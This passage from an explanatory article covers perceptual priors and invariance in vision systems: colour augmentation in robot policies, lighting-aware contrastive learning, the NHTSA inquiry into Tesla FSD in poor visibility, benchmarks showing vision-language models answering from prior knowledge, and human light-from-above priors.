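To find the fault, Watanabe and colleagues converted the camera images to greyscale. The model without augmentation fell to 0%, 10.0% and 0% on the three sets of tasks, while the augmented model scored 80.1%, 90.5% and 47.8%, almost the same as in colour. They conclude that the augmented model had learned to rely on shape and position and to treat colour as noise.

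The greyscale test alone is not enough to support that conclusion. The model without augmentation had never been trained on grey images, so its performance may have collapsed partly because they were unfamiliar. The augmented model had trained on images with the saturation reduced to as low as zero, so it could have learned to manage without colour when there is none but still use it when it is present. The test does show that the augmented model did not need colour for these tasks, which is a good reason to try it on tasks that require colour.

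The researchers ran these tests on a real robot arm. The first task was to put a red ball into a black bin, where colour didn't matter. The second was to pick out the red or the blue ball, as instructed, from two balls of the same shape. They ran 40 trials of the first task and 80 of the second for each model and type of light, using the most damaging of several candidate spotlights. The table also includes their remedy, ChromaGuard, which makes the same random changes to saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness but leaves the hue alone.

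| Training of SmolVLA | Colour irrelevant, normal light | Colour irrelevant, spotlight | Colour needed, normal light | Colour needed, spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 67.5% | 0.0% | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| Broad colour augmentation | 77.5% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| ChromaGuard (hue preserved) | 85.0% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 88.8% |

On the first task, broad augmentation appears to work well both in normal light and under the spotlight. On the second, it lowered the model's success rate in normal light by 30 percentage points. The reported failure rates imply that, in the 80 trials, the augmented model succeeded in 39 and took the wrong ball in 37, so when it picked up a ball, it chose the right one only about half the time. The model without augmentation succeeded in 63 and took the wrong ball in only 2. With ChromaGuard, the model succeeded in 76 and never took the wrong ball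 in normal light.

The evidence from a second model, π0.5, is less clear. It scored 47.5% on the colour task without augmentation, 40.0% with broad augmentation and 51.3% with ChromaGuard. These differences are within the margin of error. Most of its failures in all three cases involved the wrong-coloured ball, so its choice of colour was more or less random even without augmentation. Watanabe and colleagues suspect its earlier training is the cause. Preserving hue can stop augmentation from destroying a model's ability to use colour, but apparently can't create that ability. The evidence that augmentation destroys the ability comes from SmolVLA alone.

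ChromaGuard holds hue fixed during training, which also reflects a judgement about the task. Real coloured lamps change the hue in an image, so training did not cover that part of the problem. The model still did well under the coloured spotlight, perhaps helped by the cameras' automatic white balance, which was on throughout and roughly corrects for the light. In a harder test with red and pink objects, which differ more in saturation than in hue, it scored 82.5% in normal light and 72.5% under the spotlight, even though training had randomised saturation. The model may still have been able to tell the objects apart because scaling the saturation of a whole image leaves the red object more saturated than the pink one, which is a simple enough rule to learn.

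### Training a network to represent the light

If suppressing information about the lighting can also remove colour, it may be better for the network to represent the lighting. Zhu and colleagues tried this in June 2026 with *contrastive learning*, which trains a network without object labels by giving similar codes to images that belong together and different codes to the rest. They placed a virtual camera at 102,197 points along a path through rendered houses and recorded each view under ten kinds of lighting.

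Their network, a ResNet50, has two outputs. One groups images by content, so that nearby views of the same scene get similar codes under any lighting. The other groups images by lighting, whatever they show. The training objective is the sum of the two losses,

L = L_content + α · L_light,

with α = 1 in the main experiment and one eighth of the final code reserved for lighting. The researchers compared it with a network trained on the same images with the content loss only. They then froze both networks and trained a simple classifier or an object detector on top. The figures are averages over three runs.

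| Test | Content loss only | With lighting loss |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | 20.23% | 21.70% |
| Objects in dark photographs | 28.7% | 28.9% |
| Type of lighting in dark photographs | 50.1% | 52.8% |
| Object detection (average precision) | 48.6 | 48.9 |

The ImageNet scores are low because the networks had learned only from rendered houses. The ImageNet gain of about 1.5 points is several times the standard error, so it is probably real. An understanding of light ought to help most with recognising objects in the dark, but the gain there is 0.2 points, no larger than either network's standard error, though the content part of the code reached 29.9% on dark photographs when used alone. None of these tests shows the same object under different lights, so they are weak evidence about invariance, and the ImageNet gain might come more from the extra training signal than from any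 handling of light.

Layer-by-layer measurements showed that the network trained on content alone lost nearly half its ability to identify the lighting in its last block, so earlier layers held information that the last block discarded. Most colour augmentation consists of simple edits, such as changes to brightness, contrast, saturation, hue and gamma. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the rendered lighting with these edits, the method's advantage shrank to within the variation between runs. They attribute this to the interactions between light, shape and material that such edits leave out.

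Increasing the share of the code reserved for lighting to half lowered ImageNet accuracy to 19.36%, below that of the network with no lighting loss.

### Glare, fog and dust on the road

In October 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system after four crashes in poor visibility. FSD steers and brakes under the driver's supervision and relies entirely on cameras to detect what is ahead. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and at the same time added a *degradation detection system*, which is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras.

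NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, by the time it closed the preliminary stage in March 2026. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that in the crashes reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the impact. Tesla's records revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla told NHTSA that an update to the degradation detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

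On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA (2026) also listed six more recent incidents for analysis. An engineering analysis typically comes before a recall but is not a finding that the cars are defective. The investigation was still open on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Tesla had until 12 August to reply, according to Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”*.

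Three different faults could lie behind such a crash, and only some of them have to do with learning.

The cameras may not have captured the vehicle ahead. If low sun washes out part of an image so completely that it looks the same with or without a car, the likelihood ratio for a car is 1 and no training can extract evidence from those pixels. Different hardware or better use of the raw sensor signal might help. Tesla said in April 2025 that it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that removes the problem of glare, but in March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it.

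Alternatively, the car may have been visible but faint or oddly coloured, and the network may have failed to recognise it because it was trained on too few images of cars in fog or dust. This would be too little invariance, the same problem as in the robots, and more varied training images could reduce it.

The remaining possibility is that the system failed to detect that it could no longer perceive the road reliably. When an image gives no evidence about whether the lane is clear, a system that reports its most likely estimate falls back on its prior, which on most stretches of road probably favours a clear lane. A driver who gets no warning has no reason to doubt that estimate. NHTSA alleges this kind of defect, a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately, which could exist whether the cameras or the network failed first.

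NHTSA's questions in July follow similar lines. The agency excludes conditions that the car can handle itself, such as ordinary rain with wipers or darkness with headlights. It asks how far away the hardware can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, which would help establish the sensors' limits. Separately, it asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and then to alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all. It also wants the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Its contents are not public, and Playtech cautions that the title alone does not show that Tesla regarded removing radar as a mistake.

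The published documents don't show which of these faults occurred in each crash. Either a blinded camera or a badly trained network could explain a lost or undetected vehicle, and the public would need the recorded images to tell which was responsible.

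## Vision-language models that answer from prior knowledge

When glare obscures a camera's view of the road, a system has little to rely on except its prior, but question-answering VLMs can rely on a prior even when the picture is clear. In 2025, several leading models given sharp pictures of five-legged dogs nearly always answered that the dog had four legs.

### Expectations from text and from pictures

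Developers often build a VLM around a language model that has already learned from a vast amount of text, including that dogs have four legs and that the American flag has 50 stars. Training on photographs strengthens these expectations, because nearly every dog in them has four legs. It also teaches the model which things appear together. Xu, Wang and colleagues propose in *Causal-HalBench* that these learned co-occurrences are the main reason VLMs report objects that aren't in an image.

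Relying on a strong prior is reasonable when a picture is blurry, because an apparent fifth leg is almost certainly something else. But a sharp picture in which anyone can count five legs should be strong enough evidence to overcome the prior.

In an ordinary photograph, the prior and the image lead to the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which one the model used. In a counterfactual image, they lead to different answers. Researchers add a fifth leg to a dog, change nothing else, and know in advance which wrong answer a model will give if it relies on its prior. They don't need access to the training data, because they can safely assume that the dogs in it had four legs. As in the colour tests on robots, the right answer has changed, and a model that keeps giving the old one shows excessive invariance.

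### Five-legged dogs and four-striped shoes

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLMBias, a benchmark of such images, and tests five models on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini reasoned before answering, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1 did not. The researchers made the animals and logos with image generators, checked them by hand, and drew everything else with code. The questions were neutral ("How many legs does this animal have?") and did not name the subject.

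As a control, Vo and colleagues first showed the models 66 unaltered images. All five models scored 100% at both naming the subject and giving the usual count. On the test images, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers were the wrong answer that the researchers had predicted, a percentage the researchers call the *bias rate*.

| Task | What changed | Correct | Predicted wrong answer |
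|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Logos | Extra elements, such as a fourth Adidas stripe | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions | Half altered so that the answer reverses | 50.87% | 49.05% |
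| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.44% | 43.45% |

The models differed little. o4-mini scored 20.25%, o3 18.50%, Sonnet 3.7 16.59%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 16.02% and GPT-4.1 13.88%.

Two of the seven tasks measure something slightly different from the rest. The researchers invented the patterned grids, so no model could have memorised them, and the predicted wrong answer comes from the neighbouring cells. That error therefore reflects context within the image rather than prior knowledge. The illusions row mixes altered images with originals. Accuracy on the altered images alone was 23.74%, and using that figure would lower the seven-task average from 17.05% to about 13.2%.

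### Altered illusions

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. A model can correctly answer that they are equal either by measuring them or by recognising the illusion and recalling the textbook answer. To test which method a model uses, Vo and colleagues altered six classic illusions so that the textbook answer is wrong. In the altered Ebbinghaus figure, the two circles differ in size.

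| Model | Original illusions | Altered illusions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.17% | 5.05% |
| o3 | 91.67% | 9.09% |
| o4-mini | 90.40% | 12.12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.16% | 26.52% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 42.68% | 65.91% |

The questions were yes-or-no, and the right answer reverses between the original and altered figures, so a model that ignored the alteration would have two scores that add up to 100%. Four of the five models come within three points of that. GPT-4.1 gave the textbook answer to 92% of the originals and 95% of the altered versions. Sonnet 3.7 did better on the altered figures than on the originals, so recall of the textbook answer can't explain most of its errors. It may have tended in general to answer that things differed.

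### A prior, weak counting or poor resolution?

Vo and colleagues conclude that the models relied on memorised knowledge instead of the image. Models that count badly or can't make out the detail could give the same wrong answers, and some of the experiments rule out these explanations better than others.

The models named every subject in the controls, which establishes that they recognised the subjects but not that they can count. A model that recognises a dog and recalls that dogs have four legs will score 100% on ordinary dogs without examining their legs.

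The bias rate is better evidence. A model that merely counted badly should give a spread of wrong numbers, but about nine in ten errors were the predicted answer. The share is about the same without the illusions, whose yes-or-no questions have only one possible wrong answer. The weakness is that most of the edits change the count by one, so a model that overlooks a leg on a five-legged dog will also answer "four", even without relying on a prior.

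The flags help to settle this because half of them have a star or stripe missing, and overlooking something can't make a model count 50 stars when there are only 49. The overall bias rate was 88.92%, so even if every answer about the flags with an extra element was the usual count, at least 77.8% of answers about the flags with a missing element were too.

Poor resolution explains little of the models' low accuracy, which rose only from 15.43% to 18.28% when the longer side of the image was increased from 384 to 1,152 pixels. The size of the detail within the image may matter more. The models scored 17.57% on shoe logos but 0.44% on car logos, which usually take up much less of the image.

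The pictures were also unambiguous. Vo and colleagues showed the animals to 78 people. Those who saw them for two seconds counted the legs of altered animals correctly 93.75% of the time. Those who saw them for a fifth of a second were correct 50% of the time, and about a third of their answers were the animal's usual number of legs.

To test whether the surroundings trigger the prior, the researchers cut the objects out of the photographs and removed or substantially changed what surrounded the elements in the drawn images. Average accuracy over the five models rose by 21 points to 38.14%, and the bias rate fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. Familiar surroundings therefore caused many of the errors, although removing clutter may also have made counting easier.

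However, other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27% of the total, and only about half of the drop in predicted answers became correct answers. The models still miscounted often when the cue to the prior was weakened, so poor counting is part of the problem. This fits the earlier example of cows and camels, where the same context prior did far more damage when the object evidence was weak.

The researchers also tested LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model that was not one of the five. They trained a simple classifier on the output of its image encoder to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones, and the classifier was right 95.26% of the time. The full model was right 49.71% of the time, no better than guessing, and answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. The language model apparently had the information it needed to tell them apart but didn't use it.

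This result is weaker than it looks. The classifier learned from thousands of generated pictures and might have detected traces of the editing rather than the legs. The full model also counted poorly even without a misleading prior, scoring only 65.52% when it had to tell four plain rectangles from five.

Better counting can sometimes overcome the prior. Moondream-2B, which is much smaller than the five commercial models, has a function that counts items by marking each one's position in the image. It scored 74.36% on the altered animals, where the commercial models averaged 2.12%, but only 16.91% on logos and 1.79% on game boards.

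### Longer reasoning, tools and warnings

Vo and colleagues compared accuracy with the number of *reasoning tokens*, the fragments of text a model produces while working towards an answer, for o3, o4-mini and Grok-4. Accuracy rose with longer reasoning to a maximum of about 40%, then declined. The bias rate kept falling, so in the longest attempts the models gave the usual count less often and other wrong numbers more often.

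This is only a correlation. The models may have reasoned longest about the images that were hardest for them, in which case stopping them earlier would not have helped. For 36.1% of the questions, o3 used no reasoning tokens.

Tools for cropping and zooming raised o4-mini's accuracy only from 23.18% to 25.08% on the largest images. The model used them on about 30% of questions and answered 51.59% of those correctly, but those questions may have suited the tools better than the rest, because the model chose when to use them. Telling the five models not to assume anything from prior knowledge raised their average accuracy by less than two points.

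### Newer models

Those five models' scores date from early 2025. Vo and colleagues later added GPT-5, which scored 30.72%, and Grok-4, which scored 17.71%. Much of GPT-5's lead came from the chess pieces, where it scored 84.72%. It scored only 4.76% on animals.

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) argue that VLMBias makes it hard to tell whether a model's errors come from its prior or from ordinary limits of perception, because its edits are small and some of its counts are large. Their own benchmark has 554 pairs of ordinary and altered images, mostly with small counts and often with bigger changes, such as a giraffe with five heads. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, by having each choose from four numbers that included the true count and the usual one.

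Average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary images, at 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones. The open-weight models Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%) did better on altered images than both Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. People scored 97.5%, but this is based on a majority vote among 25 people per image, so it doesn't show individual mistakes.

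The difference between 17% and 49.5% isn't evidence of progress, because the images are different and guessing alone would score 25% on *CounterCount*. The main tests also ran with reasoning turned off, so they probably understate what some of these models can do. But when Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning on for four open-weight models, accuracy on altered images rose by only 3.8 points on average.

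The usual count made up 77% of the errors. The models gave the usual count 64–67% of the time when the researchers removed parts, as with a three-legged dog, but 22–36% of the time when they added parts. Models that simply missed parts would show the opposite pattern, because missing a part brings the count closer to the usual number only when there are too many parts. This is the clearest evidence that the models use prior knowledge to fill in what the image lacks.

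Counting ability still affects accuracy. On altered images, accuracy fell from 69% with two parts to count to 20% with seven or more.

Alzahrani and colleagues also blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which has a similar purpose to removing the background. Blurring raised accuracy by only 4.3 points. The unblurred parts often revealed the subject, so the models may still have relied on prior knowledge, but the result makes it less certain that most of the 21-point gain in VLMBias came from hiding the subject.

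The two studies found different effects from naming the subject in the question. In VLMBias, it lowered o4-mini's accuracy from 20.25% to 13.16% and Sonnet 3.7's from 16.59% to 14.18%. In *CounterCount*, replacing "parrot" with "animal" made almost no difference. Much of o4-mini's loss came from the chess pieces, so the effect of a name may depend on the task. For most subjects, recognising the picture seems to be enough to trigger the model's expectation.

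The studies also disagree about whether larger models do better. On VLMBias, the larger models in two open families, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral, had higher bias rates than the smaller ones. In *CounterCount*, larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family, except in Gemma-3. *CDH-Bench* (2026), which uses pairs of images to test commonsense expectations about more than counts, found that using a larger model does not reliably eliminate the problem. Alzahrani and colleagues object that some of its images are ambiguous.

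### Misleading cues in everyday questions

Unlike animals with extra legs, misleading cues are common in ordinary scenes. For example, a VLM may answer that it is raining when someone is carrying an umbrella in bright sunshine. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee et al., NeurIPS 2025) collects such cases into a benchmark.

They started with 11,225 questions from four existing benchmarks that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to spurious cues, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For each of these, they generated ten images with the suspected cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max was at least 30 percentage points more accurate without the cue.

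The last step is less strict than it sounds, because 30 points is only three images out of ten. If a cue had no effect and each model was right half the time, a given model would pass by chance about 13% of the time, and at least one of three independent models would pass about a third of the time. Since 124 of the 194 cases passed, chance can't explain most of the set, but some cases may have passed by chance.

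All 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing on the original 124 questions. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 35.0%, and GPT-4o scored 17.3%, partly because the researchers chose questions it had got wrong. The generated images with the cue are a fairer test. On those, the best model was o4-mini, with 50.5%, compared with 83.7% on ordinary questions from the same sources. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier.

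Yang and colleagues then trained two models on about 70% of the cases and tested them on cues that were not in the training set.

| Extra training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unseen cues | Llama-3.2-11B, unseen cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 41.6% |
| Original questions with misleading cues | 45.6% | 59.2% |
| Generated images with misleading cues | 78.4% | 80.0% |

Training on some cues clearly helped with others, although the test set had only about 25 original questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill, which is to attend to the whole scene instead of the dominant cue.

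But training on the generated images also lowered Llama's accuracy on ordinary questions by about 17 points, and Yang and colleagues report a loss of 14% for Qwen. They take this to mean that the models' ordinary performance depends partly on shortcuts. Alternatively, the models may have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which was always wrong in the training cases but is usually right elsewhere. Adding pictures of people with umbrellas in the rain to the test would help distinguish these explanations.

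## Perceptual priors in human vision

The vision-language models that counted four legs on a five-legged dog were given a clear picture. People rely on priors too, but most research on human priors uses pictures that don't contain enough information to determine what they show.

### Bumps, hollows and craters

A photograph of a crater on the Moon can look like a dome, and turning the photograph upside down usually makes it look like a crater again. This crater illusion arises because a bump lit from one side can have the same shading as a hollow lit from the other.

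Suppose we look straight down at a matte surface lit by a distant lamp, and follow its height along a line running up the page. Let s be the slope, positive where the surface rises towards the top of the page. Let k be the sideways part of the light, positive when it comes from the top, and let c be the part that comes straight down. The brightness at each point is proportional to

(c − k·s) / √(1 + s²).

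The upper side of a bump slopes down towards the top of the page, so s is negative there, and light from the top makes it bright. Replacing the bump with a hollow of the same shape reverses the sign of every slope. Moving the lamp to the bottom reverses the sign of k. If both happen, k·s and s² stay the same, and so does the whole pattern of shading. (Shadows that fall on neighbouring surfaces can break the tie, and so can looking with two eyes.)

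An assumption about the direction of light can also determine whether a viewer sees a bump or a hollow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a viewer expects light from the top 90% of the time and thinks bumps and hollows are equally common. A disc that is bright at the top could be a bump lit from above or a hollow lit from below. Both would produce the same image, so by Bayes' rule the odds depend only on the prior and are 9 to 1 for a bump. For a disc that is bright at the bottom, they are 9 to 1 for a hollow. When the Sun shines from the bottom of a crater photograph, it lights the crater's upper wall, so the crater looks like a bump.

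People also seem to have a *convexity prior*, an expectation that things bulge outwards. Scientific American describes a drawing of a disc shaded from left to right. Most people see it as a ball lit from the left, although with some effort they can see a cavity lit from the right. If our viewer thinks 60% of shapes are bumps, the odds that the disc with the bright top is a bump rise to 13.5 to 1, and the odds that the other disc is a hollow fall to 6 to 1.

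### Shaded discs and a bias to the left

The best-known demonstration comes from V. S. Ramachandran's *Perception of shape from shading* (1988), which used discs that fade from white to black. *The perception of shape from shading in a new light* (Proulx, 2014) summarises the finding as showing that people assume a single light shines on all the discs from above. People who see discs with bright tops as bumps see discs with bright bottoms as hollows. Turning the display by 90° weakens the impression of depth, as we would expect if people have a much weaker preference between lighting from the left and from the right. Surprisingly, the same turn strengthens the impression in chimpanzees.

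Ramachandran also tried to test the prior against a conflicting cue, using a hollow mask of a face lit from above. People see such a mask as an ordinary face lit from below, yet they still judged the discs as if the light came from above. The prior may have overridden the cue, or, as Proulx points out, viewers may have used the light's true direction, since it really did come from above.

On average, people assume that light comes from above and somewhat to the left. Kobayashi, Zavagno and Morikawa (2021), in *Distinct processes of lighting priors for lightness and 3-D shape perception*, measured this with a honeycomb of seven hexagons with shaded edges. They showed it at 24 angles, for half a second each time, and asked whether the central hexagon bulged out or in. The angle at which a person was most likely to see a bulge gives the assumed direction of the light. This direction averaged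 22.0° to the left of vertical for 20 students in Japan and 15.0° for 20 people in Milan.

Nobody has a good explanation for the leftward bias. One early study found a difference between right- and left-handers, perhaps because people prefer to write with the light on the side opposite their writing hand, but later studies failed to confirm the difference. Another study found little or no bias in readers of Hebrew, which runs from right to left. But the bias was no smaller in Japan, where much text runs in columns from right to left, than in Milan.

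The same people also judged which of two identical grey panels, tilted in opposite directions, looked darker. Panels that faced upwards looked darker, as if people had allowed for stronger light falling on them. In this task, the light direction they assumed was almost overhead, 1.4° to the left in Japan and 1.1° to the right in Milan. It did not correlate significantly with the direction the same person assumed when judging shape, so people may not use a single light-from-above prior for every task. However, an earlier study by Wendy Adams found positive correlations between the directions people assumed when judging shape, in visual search, and when deciding whether a difference in brightness came from light or pigment.

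*Where is the light?* (2009) estimates each observer's whole prior distribution over light directions from their answers, and reports differences between people that the average does not show. Each distribution has a peak but gives every direction some probability.

### Above the head or above the ground

"Above" could mean away from the ground or towards the top of the head, which are the same direction for anyone standing upright. Barnett-Cowan, Ernst and Bülthoff (2018), in *Gravity-dependent change in the 'light-from-above' prior*, separated the two by strapping seven men into a seat on a large robot arm. The arm tilted them sideways through a full circle in steps of 30°, and also laid them on their backs, so that no direction in the picture was up relative to gravity. In each position the men looked with one eye at shaded discs and judged whether they were convex or concave. Each man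 made 1,728 judgements.

When the men lay on their backs, they assumed that the light came from 31.9° to the left of the top of the head. In the tilted positions, the average stayed between 20° and 32° to the left. A man hanging upside down therefore judged the discs as if they were lit from near the top of his head, even though his head was pointing at the floor. Looking at a crater photograph while standing on one's head should reverse the illusion about as well as turning the photograph does.

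Gravity still had a small effect. When the head tilts, the eyes roll back slightly in their sockets, by up to about 5°, but this alone explained the average shifts poorly (R² = 0.28). Barnett-Cowan and colleagues got a much better fit (R² = 0.94) by adding a term for the organs of the inner ear that sense gravity. With φ as the tilt of the head, their fitted equation works out as

shift = −3.8° · sin 2φ − 2.6° · sin φ,

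which never exceeds about 6° in either direction. The fit is weaker evidence for the inner ear than it looks. It uses averages from seven people and two adjustable numbers, and Barnett-Cowan and colleagues acknowledge that any other process producing the same two sine waves would fit equally well.

### How strong the prior is

Viewers in these experiments can give very consistent answers even if their prior is weak. A viewer who always picks the likelier interpretation will give the same answer every time, whether the odds are 99 to 1 or 51 to 49. Shaded discs on a blank page are designed to offer no other evidence about the light, so the answers show which interpretation the prior favors but very little about how strongly.

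Researchers have to measure the weight of the prior that light comes from above against something else, as Morgenstern, Murray and Harris did in *The human visual system's assumption that light comes from above is weak* (2011). As Colombo describes the experiment, the researchers varied the strength of other cues to the light's direction while people judged shapes from their shading, then inferred how much weight people gave to the prior relative to those cues.

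We can represent the prior and a shadow cue as arrows, each as long as its weight. The prior's arrow points up the page, and the arrow for a shadow that implies light from the right points right. Their sum points in the direction from which the viewer takes the light to come, which we can infer from the viewer's judgements of shape. The two weights are equal if the sum lies 45° from vertical, and the shadow has 5.7 times the weight of the prior if it lies 80° from vertical. Morgenstern and colleagues found that barely visible cues, such as low-contrast shadows, could override the prior.

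If the prior on lighting direction is weak, accounts in which it dominates the perception of shape are generalisations from unusual pictures. Most real scenes contain shadows and highlights, and often a visible window or lamp, that show where the light comes from, so a weak prior would rarely determine the perceived shape. It could still matter a great deal in a crater photograph, which has no familiar object whose shadow would reveal the position of the Sun.

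Proulx tested the effect of a cue outside the picture, the position of the light source. He printed shaded discs on matte paper and asked people which were bumps and which were cavities. With overhead lighting, all five viewers answered as the light-from-above prior predicts. In a dark room with a lamp below the paper, the answers of 14 other people matched this prior only 48% of the time. For a third group of nine, the lamp was in the same place but a board kept its light from reaching the paper directly, and their answers matched the prior 35% of the time. The effect therefore doesn't depend on how the light strikes the grain of the paper.

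These averages mostly reflect differences between people. Six of the 14 viewers and seven of the nine judged the discs as if the lamp lit them, while the others mostly assumed light from above. Because the lamp was in plain view, this is hard to reconcile with the idea that the prior is always overridden when a cue is clearly visible. However, the groups were small, and some viewers may have reasoned from the lamp's position instead of seeing the discs differently.

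Proulx describes an older experiment in which Berbaum, Bever and Chung (1983) lit a real muffin pan from below and used mirrors to make the light seem to come from above. People judged the pan's shape by where they remembered the light to be. Adding sticks whose shadows revealed the light's true direction did not make the hollows look like bumps. A belief about where the lamp is can evidently override shadows, even if shadows usually override the general expectation of light from above.

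### Retraining by touch

Chickens raised in cages lit from below still behaved as if light came from above, which suggests that their prior is innate. The prior is more flexible in people. Colombo cites a study of children aged 4 to 12 in which younger children relied more on the convexity prior than older children did, and the light-from-above prior gained influence only later. One proposed reason is that light doesn't come from a consistent direction relative to a child's body until the child can walk.

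Adams, Graf and Ernst found that experience can change adults' assumption that light comes from above (*Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior*, 2004). In the experiment described in their conference abstract, *Re-learning the light source prior* (2004), people first judged the shape of shaded discs by eye, which revealed the direction of light that each person assumed. They then touched the discs while looking at them. The discs that felt like bumps were shaded as bumps would be if the light came from 30° to one side of the assumed direction. When people judged by eye alone again, their assumed direction had shifted slightly towards the trained one.

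People might have just memorised which discs felt like bumps, so the researchers also had people judge the lightness of a figure resembling a folded card, before and after the same training with discs. Those judgements also shifted, and memories of how discs felt could not have caused that. This result is hard to reconcile with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that people assume different lighting directions when judging shape and lightness, unless training can change two separate priors at once.

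Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010), in *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, asked what makes the training work. One group of 11 looked with one eye and learned the true shapes by touch. Another 11 also had a view through both eyes, which revealed the shapes from the start. The second group learned much less despite having more information, and its assumed direction did not differ significantly from its starting point until the last test on the second day. A third group of ten touched nothing and received the two-eyed view only intermittently, at the moments when someone in the first group had been touching a disc, and it learned as much as the first group.

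The groups that learned well had first misperceived a disc and then discovered their error. Adams and colleagues call this the "oops" factor and conclude that people revise a prior mainly when it has caused a mistake. People don't learn if a second cue keeps them from making the mistake.

The shift was still measurable several days later, although the participants had spent that time in ordinary surroundings, where most light presumably came from overhead. If the training had altered one general prior, everyday experience should have reversed the change. Adams and colleagues think that people used the new assumption in the laboratory and the old one everywhere else. *Learning different light prior distributions for different contexts* supports this explanation. After a few hours of training, its participants assumed that red light came from roughly overhead and green light from a direction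 10° away.

*Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior* reports a visual search experiment in which people looked for an odd disc among others. Touch training changed their convexity prior in this task but not their light-from-above prior.

### Surveyors who see the landscape lit from below

Surveyors at the Ordnance Survey, Britain's mapping agency, get years of this kind of training at work. They examine aerial photographs with north at the top. In Britain the Sun shines mainly from the south, so the light in these photographs comes from the bottom, as it does in a crater photograph that looks like a dome.

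Skog, Meese and colleagues (2024), in *Classification images for aerial images capture visual expertise for binocular disparity*, compared six surveyors with 2 to 20 years of experience to six novices. Each person viewed 10,000 stereoscopic pictures and judged whether each showed a hedge or a ditch. The researchers turned about half of the pictures upside down, which moved the light from the bottom to the top, and separately reversed the depth in about half. They also added noise to the pictures, in the form of random patches of brightness and depth. To map which parts of a picture influenced each person's answers, they averaged the noise from trials where the person answered "hedge" and subtracted the average from trials where the person answered "ditch".

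A viewer who assumes light comes from above expects a hedge to be brightest along its upper side. In the novices' average map, the brightness that suggested a hedge peaked about 3 pixels above the middle of the 128-pixel picture, while in the experts' map it peaked almost exactly in the middle. The novices' answers also fit the assumption of light from above more closely than the experts' did, and some experts tended to answer as if light came from below. Nobody mentioned the direction of sunlight when asked how they had decided.

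The evidence is thin, with only six people in each group. The difference in bias was significant (p = 0.042) only in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.08. The groups' results also overlapped considerably. People were not randomly assigned to become surveyors, so the groups could have differed before any training.

The experts relied mainly on stereoscopic depth, while the novices made more use of brightness. Paying less attention to shading would reduce the experts' lighting bias even if their prior had never changed. This can't easily explain why some experts had the opposite bias, since ignoring shading should only reduce the bias to zero.

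### The dress

In February 2015 a photograph of a striped dress spread online because some people saw it as blue and black and others as white and gold. The real dress was blue and black. In *Striking individual differences in color perception uncovered by 'the dress' photograph*, Lafer-Sousa, Hermann and Conway (2015) asked 1,401 people what they saw. Of these, 57% answered blue and black and 30% white and gold.

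The usual explanation is that people assume different lighting. The same ambiguity makes a white ball in red light match a red ball in white light. Suppose the pale stripes have red, green and blue pixel values of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.70 (invented numbers again), and each viewer divides them by the values of the light they assume.

| Assumed light | Light (red, green, blue) | Inferred surface (red, green, blue) | Appearance |
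|---|---|---|---|
| Bluish, as in shade | 0.64, 0.71, 1 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | White or pale grey |
| Yellowish, as from a lamp | 1, 0.95, 0.75 | 0.45, 0.53, 0.93 | Blue |

The photograph is overexposed and shows little of its surroundings, so it gives viewers little to correct a wrong assumption with.

Pascal Wallisch tested this explanation in *Illumination assumptions account for individual differences* (2017), using an online survey of about 13,000 people. Those who thought the dress was in shadow were more likely to see it as white and gold. But the causation could run the other way, because someone who sees a white dress in a bluish picture has good reason to conclude that it is in shadow. Wallisch therefore also asked about sleep. People who get up early presumably see more daylight, which is bluer than lamplight, and they were more likely to see white and gold. Sleeping habits are a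 rough proxy for the light a person has been exposed to, but they don't depend on how the person sees the dress.

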